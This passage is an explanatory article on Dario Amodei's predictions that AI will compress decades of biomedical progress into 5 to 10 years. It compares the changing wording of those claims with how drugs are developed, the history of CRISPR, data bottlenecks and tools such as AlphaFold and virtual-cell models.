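# Dario Amodei's August 2026 prediction that AI will speed up cancer and Alzheimer's research

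## What Amodei predicted, and how a medicine is developed

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Since October 2024 he has argued that AI could compress many decades of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. In the second half of 2026, a much wider public heard a stronger version of the prediction, that AI will cure most diseases in that time, including cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares on the stock market for the first time. A new medicine usually takes more than ten years to get from a laboratory idea to a pharmacy, so the prediction depends on which parts of that process AI can shorten, and by how much.

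### The post of 15 August 2026

Amodei's August statement began as a reply to an investor. On 14 August, Gavin Baker, the chief investment officer of the hedge fund Atreides Management, appeared on the technology podcast All-In. He said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker added that he would probably not bet on it. The Chinese technology writer 瓦砾村夫 (2026) reports in *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* that Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, called the story completely false, and that Amodei, who rarely posts on social media, then replied on X himself.

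Most of that answer, posted on Saturday 15 August, was not about medicine. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) describes a long first part on regulation and the concentration of power. Amodei then rejected the complaint that his own warnings had turned people against AI, but he agreed that the public has a poor opinion of it. He called this "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that started decades before the current technology. He thought marketing would not fix it, because most people would see an advertisement about AI curing cancer as deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

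After this admission, Amodei said that Anthropic was moving quickly into biology and medicine. According to Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026), he hoped for "incredible results in the coming years and some early glimmers in the coming months". Ma's article gives the impression that the glimmers already existed, but Amodei spoke of them as still to come and announced no medical result that day.

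### Where the figure of 5 to 10 years comes from

The 5-to-10-year figure appears in The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026), published on 28 August. The article attributes to "a recent post" the view that AI could help cure most human diseases within the next five to ten years, but it doesn't quote Amodei directly or date the post. Neither Ma's account of the 15 August post nor Constantin's, in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (2026), includes this figure. The News International article also mentions Amodei's point about earning trust through real results, so the reporter may have been describing the 15 August post and mixed in the older figure, or may have seen a later post. The exact August wording of the 5-to-10-year claim is therefore unconfirmed.

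In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that with AI, biology and medicine would advance as far in 5 to 10 years as human scientists alone would take them in 50 to 100. He called this his "basic prediction", which Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes, and named the result the compressed 21st century. Later retellings often omit that the 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives, by which Amodei means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run in millions of copies. He thought this might happen as early as 2026 but could take much longer.

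He has since restated the idea several times. On 23 January 2025, on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he suggested that AI could double human lifespans in as little as five to ten years, "if we really get this AI stuff right", according to a news report that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with him in November 2025. *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), summarises his comments. He said that AI working with the best scientists could make medical progress ten times faster, fitting a century of advances into 5 to 10 years. He also said that AI might in time help to find treatments for most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and even double the human lifespan.

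Amodei gave the next version of his prediction on 23 September 2026. Minutes before a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI, he announced on X that Claude had found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect *Staphylococcus* bacteria. *Claude Found a Mysterious CRISPR-Like System* (Phelan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biologists suggested a broad area of research. About 950 copies of Claude then searched some 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins and picked out the system after 21 hours. Claude proposed experiments, and the human team carried them out. The system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted into a tool for editing genes. Amodei wrote that its function and its usefulness, "if any", were not yet clear, and the computer scientist Dimitri Perrin saw no evidence that it works as CRISPR does. It may be one of the promised glimmers, but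 it is a finding in basic biology, a long way from a treatment.

Reports differ in how strongly they state the prediction he attached to this news. The Chinese business outlet 界面新闻, in *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内"治愈大多数疾病* (2026), gives the most careful version, which is that curing most diseases in 5 to 10 years, hard as that sounds, might still happen if AI can be applied at every stage of biomedical research and development. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, shortened this to AI that "could help cure most diseases" in the same period. The shorter version omits the condition about every stage of research, and most of the argument about medicine depends on that condition.

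Amodei's boldest wording dates from 10 November 2026, when Anthropic began marketing its shares. In a video for investors, about 42 minutes long according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), he named cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness. *Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". A post on X with 2.45 million views, reproduced in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026), made the claim stronger, with a caption that has Amodei predicting that all four "will be cured in less than 10 years".

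| Date | Occasion | What AI would do | When the clock starts | Calendar years implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 | When powerful AI arrives | 2031–2036 if it arrived in 2026; later if it comes later |
| January 2025 | Davos panel | Possibly double human lifespans | Seemingly at once, if AI goes well | 2030–2035 at the earliest |
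| November 2025 | *60 Minutes* | Speed up medicine tenfold; help treat most cancers | When AI works alongside top scientists | None fixed |
| 15 August 2026 | Post on X | Produce "incredible results" | At once | None beyond "the coming years" |
| 28 August 2026 | News paraphrase of a post | Help cure most diseases | Seemingly at once | 2031–2036 |
| 23 September 2026 | Post on X | Perhaps cure most diseases | Seemingly at once, if AI is used at every stage | 2031–2036 |
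| 10 November 2026 | Video for investors | Make four groups of disease "relics of the past" | At once | Before November 2036 |

Two things changed between the first row and the last, and one is the predicted outcome. In 2024 the headline claim was that research would speed up, which can happen without ending any particular disease. By November 2026 the claim was that the diseases would be gone. Ending a disease takes more than a cure. Doctors have been able to cure hepatitis C with a course of tablets since the mid-2010s, but tens of millions of people still live with it. For cancer to disappear, researchers would have to find treatments for its many forms, companies would have to prove and make them, and health systems would have to get them to patients.

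The change is smaller than the two headlines suggest, though, because the 2024 essay already predicted more than faster research. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) compares the essay with the video disease by disease. In the essay, Amodei expected AI to eliminate most cancers but thought that some rare or difficult ones might persist. For Alzheimer's, he put his hopes in prevention, since existing damage could be hard to undo. He also discussed better treatments for heart disease and research aimed at curing or preventing most mental illnesses. The main change in the video was that it dropped the exceptions. The Davos remark about doubled lifespans also does not fit a pattern of claims growing steadily bolder.

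The other change is in when the 5 to 10 years start. The 2024 wording counted them from the arrival of powerful AI, so if that came in 2035, the compressed century would run until between 2040 and 2045, and Amodei would still have been right. Under the November wording, he would have been wrong since 2036. The two timelines are close for anyone who shares his view of AI's progress. In January 2026, he repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be one or two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". If it arrived in 2027 or 2028, the 5 to 10 years would end between 2032 and 2038. The video can therefore be read as the old prediction, with the arrival of powerful AI treated as all but certain. He did not explain it that way to investors, and a listener who doubts that powerful AI is so near cannot tell from the video that the date depends on it.

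Anthropic's written case to the same investors was more guarded. In a letter that Constantin quotes, the seven co-founders expected AI to speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia", and to bring cures for major diseases "within reach". The quoted passages have no deadline. The difference may be partly because Amodei was speaking on camera, while lawyers had reviewed the letter. Still, the letter is much closer to what Amodei wrote in 2024.

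### Public trust and the share sale

Anthropic had a financial interest in how people received Amodei's prediction. On 11 August, four days before his post, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was telling potential investors that its work in health care and biology would improve public feeling about AI (summarised in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pitches Healthcare AI as Answer to Public Skepticism*). Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) noted that Anthropic's revenue had grown 14-fold in the second quarter. Constantin wrote in August that the company's backers expected its stock market listing to value it at $2 trillion, and that this valuation depended almost entirely on what the technology would do in future.

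Constantin cites a Pew Research Center survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Lloyd Price, a partner at the health-technology advisory firm Nelson Advisors, told Axios that the AI industry's move into medicine was "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play" and a way to find new revenue.

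Amodei published the main idea two years before the share sale, in an essay with more caveats than the sale video, so the commercial motive explains the timing and the missing caveats better than it explains the belief itself. The motive also doesn't make the prediction false. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes curing cancer as a nearly universal theme among the heads of AI companies, and quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI musing that 10 gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to work out how to cure it. It also reports that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has yet reached the market, and on that record Amodei's August admission was correct.

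Amodei's idea that cures would win trust met more resistance than his admission did. According to Constantin, an OpenAI employee replied that drug companies produce advances all the time and are still among the least trusted businesses. She wrote that people would also judge AI companies on their prices, access, lobbying and secrecy, and on who ends up with the gains and the power. This is a good objection, partly because it follows from Amodei's own diagnosis. If people distrust AI companies because they have distrusted large companies for decades, then the drug industry is the natural test of whether cures win trust, and so far its life-saving medicines have not won it much. Axios adds that many Americans blame drug companies' profits for high drug prices. An AI company that sold a cancer cure at a high price would face the same criticism.

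Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a long-standing advocate of open models, answered that the only way forward was widely available AI. His complaint is about who controls the technology, so a cure owned by one company would not resolve it. In the November video, Amodei argued that the company that handles the risks well will earn society's "license to operate". The software developer and blogger Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, found this the most compelling justification for Anthropic's approach that he had seen, but suspected that so much talk of danger would lead people to trust no AI company.

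Fidji Simo, a co-founder of the biotechnology company Chronicle Bio, wrote that Amodei's point that AI must deliver real medical breakthroughs was "spot on", though she disagrees with him on most things. Benzinga's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment* reports her warning that people too often assume smarter models will lead directly to cures. She thinks more capable models will not be enough by themselves, and that biological data is part of what is missing.

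### How a medicine is developed

To get from a smarter AI model to a cure, researchers have to go through a series of steps that have changed little in outline for decades. They first have to find out what goes wrong in the body. In 1960, Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an abnormal chromosome in the cells of patients with chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Other scientists did not trace its effect to a single overactive enzyme until the 1980s. That enzyme became the target, meaning the molecule or process in the body that a drug is meant to change.

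Chemists or biologists then look for a substance that acts on the target. They may test many thousands of compounds, or design an antibody, and then repeatedly alter the most promising ones until one is strong enough, stays in the body long enough and has little effect on other molecules. The substance they choose to develop is called the drug candidate. For this leukaemia it was imatinib, which patients first took in 1998, 38 years after the first clue.

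Before anyone takes a candidate drug, its makers test it in cells and animals to learn which doses cause harm and how the body absorbs and breaks it down. They also work out how to manufacture it to a consistent quality. In the United States, they then submit the results of this preclinical work to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can stop a human trial from starting.

Testing in people usually has three phases. In phase 1, doctors give the candidate to a few dozen people and raise the dose step by step to see what is safe. These people are often healthy volunteers, but for cancer drugs they are usually patients. In phase 2, doctors give the candidate to up to a few hundred patients and look for early signs of benefit. In phase 3, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to receive either the candidate or a comparison, which may be a placebo or the best existing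 treatment. The researchers choose the trial's endpoint in advance, which is the outcome they will measure, such as survival or memory decline. With a slow disease, they may have to wait years for that outcome, however quickly they can analyse the data afterwards.

If the results are good, the company applies for approval. The regulator's staff check the evidence on benefit, harm and manufacturing. The FDA aims to finish this review 6 to 10 months after it accepts an application. If the regulator approves the drug, doctors can prescribe it, and how soon patients get it depends on supply and payment.

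The speed of drug development can be measured in two ways. Time per drug is the number of years from the start of a project to approval. Drugs per year is the number of new drugs that regulators approve annually, and it can rise even if time per drug stays the same, because companies can develop more drugs at once. More drugs per year would partly deliver the faster progress Amodei described in 2024, but meeting a deadline depends on time per drug. OpenAI puts the average length of clinical trials at nearly 7.5 years. If that covers all three phases, a medicine would have to enter its first human trial by about the middle of 2028 to win approval before November 2036, unless trials become shorter.

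## The argument that AI could speed up biology tenfold

The reasoning behind the figure of 5 to 10 years starts with how much, and how soon, greater intelligence helps with any task. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed thinking about intelligence the way economists think about labour and machinery. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He suggested estimating the returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster or better a task gets done when someone applies more or smarter thinking and everything else stays the same. Once thinking is plentiful, the pace of work depends on whatever is still scarce.

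Amodei rejected two simple answers. One is that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days, which he thought impossible because experiments and new hardware take time. The other is that real-world data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that a superhuman AI would add very little. He credited the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising this as a serious concern, but found it just as implausible. He could think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very able people would solve much faster, especially if they could order materials and direct experiments as well as think.

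### The five limits

Amodei listed five limits that could remain however intelligent AI becomes. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to run experiments one after another because each builds on the last. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubted that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The third is that some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. The fourth is human constraints, such as the law on clinical trials and the duty not to harm patients. The fifth is physical law, which intelligence can't change.

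For biology, he thought the first three mattered most and were linked. He had once collected data on proteins using mass spectrometry, and he recalled that the measurements did not show which types of cell the proteins came from, where in the cell they had been, or what point in its cycle the cell had reached. Biologists have large amounts of data like this, but they lack clean data that isolates one effect from thousands of others. Human constraints apply later, when a drug reaches clinical trials.

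Most of these limits can loosen over time. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they can now learn only from live animals. They might build an instrument that collects the missing data, or find ways to make trials cheaper and less bureaucratic. Amodei therefore expected these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but he thought AI would find ways around more and more of them, except for the laws of physics. He applied the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI. He thought this would probably happen but would speed up science less than people imagine, because by then intelligence would no longer be the scarce input.

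The five limits are a useful way to organise the question, but Amodei put no number on any of them. He got the tenfold figure from a separate argument about how biologists make their most important discoveries.

### From one discovery a year to ten

Much of Amodei's argument rests on the premise that AI will be a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything a human biologist does. It would design experiments, invent new methods of measurement, and either control laboratory robots or tell people what to do, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students. Many biologists instead think of AI as a tool for analysing data, and conclude that it cannot help much where the data are poor. Amodei called this the most common misconception about his view. The premise matters because a virtual biologist would not be limited to existing data and could run experiments to collect more.

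Amodei then claimed that most progress in biology comes from a tiny number of discoveries. He guessed that scientists make about one of these a year. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, better microscopes, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and optogenetics, which makes nerve cells fire when light shines on them. He also counted CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram a patient's immune cells to attack cancer, and a few ideas, such as the germ theory of disease.

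He believed that biologists could make such discoveries ten times as fast if there were many more talented, creative researchers. The same few people often make several of them, which he took as a sign of skill, because discoveries that depended mostly on luck and long searches would be spread among more people. Researchers could often have made them years earlier, and the scientific community was slow to support some of the most promising, including the work behind mRNA vaccines. Many also began as small projects or afterthoughts, so large budgets cannot have been decisive.

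Amodei thought that many discoveries, perhaps most, do not have to wait for others, so a large number of AI copies could pursue them at the same time. He pointed to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a proof of principle in one narrow area. Ten discoveries a year instead of one would give 50 to 100 in 5 to 10 years, as many as biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years. He called the tenfold rate a guess and meant it as a minimum.

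He did not predict a hundredfold speedup because experiments take time and scientists rarely get things right at the first attempt. If a project needs *n* successive rounds of experiments and each round lasts *t*, it cannot finish sooner than *n* × *t*. Five rounds of a six-month mouse study take two and a half years, whether one AI is in charge or a million, though the extra copies can start other projects.

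That explains two remarks in the essay that at first seem to conflict. Amodei was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, although both would mean progress at a hundred times the normal rate or more. A decade leaves time for several rounds of experiments, which would not fit into a single year. He therefore saw a limit on how quickly any single discovery can be finished, but set no firm limit on how many could be under way at once. For medicine, this makes a large rise in drugs per year easier to defend than an equally large fall in time per drug.

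The argument also depends on new discoveries turning into treatments quickly. Amodei expected this because he blamed much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, and thought a drug with a large effect could get through trials in about a year.

### Why CRISPR took 25 years

Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR. He wrote that biologists had known of this bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. If the delay came from a lack of insight, a virtual biologist might have saved most of that time.

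In *The Heroes of CRISPR*, the geneticist Eric Lander reconstructed the history of CRISPR from papers, interviews and journals' rejection letters. He is not a neutral source, since he headed the Broad Institute, which was then in a patent dispute over CRISPR. The article set off a major backlash online (WBUR, 2016). But the quarrel was mainly about who deserved credit for the final steps, so it matters less for his account of the early years, when most of the delay occurred.

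| Years | What researchers did | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1995 | Noticed strange repeated DNA in *E. coli*, then in salt-loving microbes | Someone to see that the repeats mattered |
| 1995–2003 | Looked for the purpose of the repeats and of the "spacer" DNA between them | Virus DNA to compare with the spacers |
| 2003–2005 | Matched spacers to viruses and proposed an immune system | A journal willing to publish |
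| 2005–2008 | Confirmed the immune system and proposed using it to edit genes | Experiments on how it works |
| 2008–2013 | Found the remaining parts and made the system work in human cells | A missing RNA molecule and much trial and error |

The first years fit Amodei's account best. A Japanese team described the repeats in 1987 but attached little importance to them. Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Spain, found similar repeats in a very different microbe and realised they must do something important. *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology* recounts that he found the Japanese paper by searching the literature by hand, as scientists then had to. An AI that had read all the literature might have connected the two sets of repeats as soon as the second was published.

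Mojica spent the next and longest stretch trying to find out where the spacers came from by comparing them with every DNA sequence on record. His early attempts found nothing. In August 2003, after the databases had grown, he tried again, and one spacer matched a virus that infects *E. coli*. The strain that carried the spacer was known to resist that virus. By the end of the week he had checked 4,500 spacers. Of the 88 that resembled a known sequence, two-thirds matched viruses or other invading DNA. *CRISPR/Cas-Mediated Genome Engineering in Plants* also attributes the long mystery to a lack of sequence data. However clever he was, Mojica could not have matched a spacer to a virus that nobody had sequenced.

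Someone who had guessed the answer in 1995 could have sequenced the right viruses on purpose, but scientists had many guesses at the time, including gene regulation and DNA repair, and sequencing was slow and expensive. The timing also suggests that data was the main obstacle, because when several groups find the same thing within months of each other, it has usually just become possible to find. Two French groups published the same link between spacers and invading DNA in 2005, and a scientist at a French maker of dairy cultures had noticed by late 2004 that bacteria with certain spacers resisted viruses.

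Four journals then rejected Mojica's paper, and he needed about 18 months to get it published. This supports Amodei's complaint that the scientific community is slow to back good ideas, but an AI author would have had to convince the same editors.

The idea of using CRISPR to edit genes came sooner than Amodei's figure of 25 years implies. Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer published the idea in 2008, three years after the first papers on what CRISPR was for. They applied for a patent but later abandoned it because they had too little experimental proof. Making the idea work took more than four more years. A necessary RNA molecule was still unknown, and Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jörg Vogel found it only when they used a new, much faster kind of sequencing to catalogue the RNA in a bacterium. Feng Zhang, at the Broad Institute, got a weak effect in human cells by April 2011 and then spent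 about a year trying different versions of each part. In September 2012, experts still doubted that the method would work well in human cells.

Better thinking alone might have saved several of the 25 years, mostly at the beginning and in the final stage of trial and error. It could not have saved most of them, because the longest delay ended only when enough DNA had been sequenced. Once the data existed, one person with a word processor and a search program solved the central puzzle in a week. Lander points out that researchers found the repeats, their function and the missing RNA by exploring large data sets, often with no particular hypothesis. AI now does this kind of work quickly, as the 21-hour search by copies of Claude in September 2026 showed. The history of CRISPR is therefore good evidence that intelligence speeds up research where data already exists, and weaker evidence that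 it can make up for data nobody has collected.

### Counting breakthroughs after the fact

Amodei's other evidence comes from looking at what successful discoveries had in common. Many came from small, neglected projects, but nobody knows how many similar projects failed, and CRISPR alone cannot settle that. Without that number, it is impossible to say how many discoveries another thousand clever researchers would have made. The best test would be a field that suddenly gained many talented people while its tools and data stayed the same, but Amodei offered no such case.

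Amodei's point that the same few people make many of the discoveries can also be read in more than one way. Zhang is a good example for Amodei, since he helped develop optogenetics before he worked on CRISPR, and both are on the essay's list. But he had also trained and worked at some of the world's richest research universities, and early success tends to bring money and good students. Most of the other scientists in Lander's history had no such record. Many did their most important work near the start of their careers, and several did it in unlikely places, such as a dairy company and the French defence ministry. That supports the claim about small projects but counts against the idea that a handful of exceptional people make most of the discoveries.

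Amodei gave no source for his estimate that the major discoveries drive over half of progress, and the predicted speedup is sensitive to it. If they drive exactly half and the other half keeps its old pace, ten times as many discoveries would make biology 5.5 times as fast (half of 10 plus half of 1). If they drive 90%, biology would be 9.1 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require the rest of progress to become ten times as fast too. Amodei assumed that it would, since he thought the rest of biology and medicine "mostly follows" from these discoveries.

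The history of the drug industry gives some reason to doubt this. Jacob Kimmel, who runs NewLimit, a company that develops treatments for ageing, discussed "Eroom's law" with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. This is the steady fall since the 1950s in the number of new medicines that companies produce for each billion dollars they invest. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the rule that computer chips keep getting more powerful. The trend does not show that extra researchers would find few new tools, because money is a poor measure of talent and the rising cost of trials may explain much of the fall. But several of the tools on Amodei's list arrived during those decades, and Kimmel says the decline continued despite a series of new technologies.

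Abhishaike Mahajan, who works at a start-up that uses AI to develop cancer therapies, makes a similar argument in the interview *AI After Drug Development*. Mahajan does not count a shortage of drug candidates among the real bottlenecks in finding new treatments, and discusses how AI could help with those bottlenecks. Amodei could answer that past tools mostly produced weak drugs and that better tools would produce drugs strong enough to pass trials quickly. That may be right, but it is a prediction about future drugs that the record of past discoveries does not support.

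His claim that many discoveries are independent is easier to accept, but some depend on earlier tools. CRISPR depended on sequencing twice, first for the virus databases and then to find the missing RNA. General tools such as sequencing and CRISPR may well be the discoveries that others most often depend on. If so, the gain would be less than tenfold in the first few years after powerful AI arrives, and might be more in later years.

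Parallel work also needs people and equipment. According to Niko McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, the United States has more than 500,000 life-science researchers. A million virtual biologists would outnumber them by nearly two to one, and each would need a person or a robot to do its experiments, so there would be too few people and too little equipment to keep up. Robots could help, but McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, on their limits. Rodriques's laboratory once took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. A robot would have to detect the oily film in the dish, and Rodriques expects people to stay closely involved until robots can do that.

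### Data that has to be grown

In an essay published within weeks of Amodei's, McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but emphasizes the laboratory, where he thinks many of biology's bottlenecks lie and faster computing does not directly help. Biologists struggle to predict the answers to even simple questions. If they put a plant gene into *E. coli*, they cannot say for certain whether the bacterium will make a working protein until they try it. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe in the world, yet hundreds of its genes still have no known function. When scientists deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal.

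Biology experiments are slow. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Experiments are also expensive, so biologists run fewer than they would like. McCarty concluded that AI will speed up biology, but that scientists first need faster experiments and better measurements, partly because AI models have to learn from the results.

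Transformer explains that DeepMind could train AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a large, tidy archive of the shapes of real proteins, which scientists had worked out over decades. Most questions about disease have no such archive, and much of the data could be collected only as fast as living bodies age. Martin Borch Jensen, the chief scientific officer of Gordian Biotechnology, told Transformer that AI will get stuck on questions that need "data that we can't scale". Kimmel gives the example of a company that wants to know whether a treatment makes monkeys live longer. It has to wait for the monkeys to die, and it cannot afford to do that with thousands of them.

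Tom Reed applies the objection to the arrival of powerful AI itself. He argues that AI systems improving themselves inside a data centre will not quickly become superhuman in every field, because they will run short of feedback from the real world. They would get better at whatever they can measure there. If he is right, AI could far surpass people at programming some years before it surpasses the best human biologists, and the 5 to 10 years for medicine would start later.

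Amodei had already accepted much of this, since speed and data are on his list of limits. He replies that most of the great discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, so a virtual biologist would work on the bottleneck that McCarty describes. McCarty's examples support Amodei. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping every connection in a mouse's brain would take 17 years and cost $10 billion, and the non-profit E11 Bio hopes to do it for under $100 million. Researchers made this progress without powerful AI, and McCarty thinks the remaining bottlenecks could be removed without it too, though AI would probably help to remove them sooner.

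Transformer argues that scientists cannot watch tumour cells evolve because measuring what is in a cell kills it, but McCarty describes two methods that keep the cell alive. Live-seq draws off as little as a trillionth of a litre of fluid from a living cell and reads the RNA in it, and researchers at Caltech have engineered cells to send out samples of their own RNA. Both are a long way from following a tumour inside a patient, but they show that what looks like a biological limit can be a limit of the available tools.

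This reply is much stronger for fast processes in cells than for slow ones in people. A new instrument can measure a protein in the blood in minutes, but learning whether that protein predicts who will be ill in ten years requires comparing the measurements with people's health ten years later. Stored blood samples from people whose later health is on record can sometimes provide that answer immediately, but they cannot show the ten-year effects of a new drug that nobody has taken for that long.

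Some critics think Amodei underestimates what intelligence can do. The LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* and the discussion below it argue that a mind far beyond human level would overcome obstacles that seem fundamental to people. Amodei had told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that "at some level, you just have to try things", and that he doubted a godlike AI would do much better in biology than 100 million geniuses. One commenter called this view extremely overconfident, because nobody knows what a superintelligence could discover from existing data. Others replied that even an AI that knew all the laws of physics could not deduce from them what a dog is, and would have to learn the particular facts of biology by observation.

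The critics have a stronger case about the number of experiments. Human scientists waste many of them, and a much smarter AI might need only a fraction as many, though nobody can yet say how small a fraction. Amodei's tenfold guess could therefore be too low. But even an AI that needs one study where people would have needed twenty still has to wait for that study to finish, which takes five years if it follows patients for that long.

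## Finding the causes of disease with AI

Biologists look for the cause of a disease by repeating a cycle. They read what others have found, form a hypothesis, choose an experiment, run it and interpret the result, which suggests the next hypothesis. By late 2026 AI could do much of the work in every step except running the experiment. That is the slowest step in most projects, so it determines how fast the research goes.

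### One cycle of research

AI has made reading research much quicker. Facts about a single gene may be spread across thousands of papers and a dozen databases, each with its own format. In Claude Science, a research workbench from Anthropic, a biologist can ask a question in plain language. AI agents, which are copies of a model that each work on a task independently, then search the databases and journals and combine what they find.

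AI can also suggest hypotheses, but biologists often have more ideas than they can afford to test. In Goldman's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Jonah Cool, who heads Anthropic's life sciences partnerships, gives the example of a laboratory with 100 possible experiments and money for 10. If only one of the 100 would reveal the cause of a disease, finding it by running random batches of 10 would take 5.5 batches on average. With an AI that always ranked that experiment in the top 10, it would take one. AI could therefore speed up research a lot without making any experiment faster, though Cool gives no figure for how well Claude ranks experiments.

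Interpreting results has also become faster, at least for some kinds of data. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude completed complex analyses of chemical data in minutes. It is harder to tell whether an AI has interpreted a messy biological dataset correctly. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes an earlier test, BixBench, that grades a model on whether its conclusions match those of scientists. This works for settled questions, but a model would lose marks for finding something the scientists had missed.

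Software does little to shorten experiments. Claude designed new proteins in the summer of 2026, but two outside companies had to make and test them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that this physical work still takes weeks. Suppose a research cycle takes four weeks of reading, planning and analysis and eight weeks in the laboratory. If AI cut the four weeks to nothing, research would go only 1.5 times as fast. A larger gain would require AI to reduce the number of cycles or someone to speed up the laboratory work.

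### Why AlphaFold worked

AlphaFold is the best example of AI replacing laboratory work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which determines much of what the protein does. Biologists often needed months or years to work out one shape. In a 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the test shapes about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. Two years later, DeepMind released predictions for about 200 million proteins, nearly all that scientists had catalogued.

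This was possible partly because the Protein Data Bank by then held about 170,000 measured protein shapes in a standard format. DeepMind could also use databases of related proteins from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together as proteins evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein.

The task also had a well-defined output. Given the order of a protein's amino acids, a program had to predict the position of each atom. Finally, the predictions could be checked fairly. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have predicted protein shapes that had recently been measured but not yet published, and independent assessors have compared the predictions with the measurements. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4 out of 100, and researchers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

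However, a protein's shape is rarely the cause of a disease. AlphaFold might have helped the chemists who developed imatinib, but it could not have shown that an overactive enzyme drives chronic myeloid leukaemia. To find causes, an AI would have to predict what happens in a whole cell or patient, where the same three conditions are met much less fully.

| | Shape of a protein | Response of a cell | Disease in a patient |
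|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | About 170,000 measured shapes | Millions of cells, but many of the experiments use a few cell lines grown in dishes | Scattered health records and few samples from inside diseased organs |
| Output | Position of each atom | Activity of thousands of genes, which differs between cell types and over time | Symptoms, scans and survival, often over decades |
| Check | Compare with the measured shape | Repeat the experiment, then choose one of many ways to score the match | Follow people for years or run a trial |

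Large health studies provide some of the missing evidence in people. UK Biobank holds genetic and medical data on half a million volunteers. An inherited gene variant works like a small natural experiment because people carry it from birth. If carriers of a variant get a disease less often, the gene is a good place to look for a cause. But these studies usually don't show what the gene does or in which cells.

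### Models of cells against simple rules

Many groups are now trying to do for cells what DeepMind did for proteins. They train large models on records of which genes are active in millions of single cells, and use them to predict what will happen when someone switches a gene on or off or adds a drug. Biologists call such a model a virtual cell. With a reliable one, a laboratory could try thousands of possible causes of a disease on a computer and run experiments on only the most likely few.

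One obstacle is that reading gene activity usually destroys the cell, so researchers have to compare one group of cells with another. Another is the enormous number of possible experiments, because each combination of genes may act differently in each type of cell.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven models with some deliberately simple rules. They used data from leukaemia cells in which other scientists had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the other half. The simple rule for a pair was to add the two separate effects:

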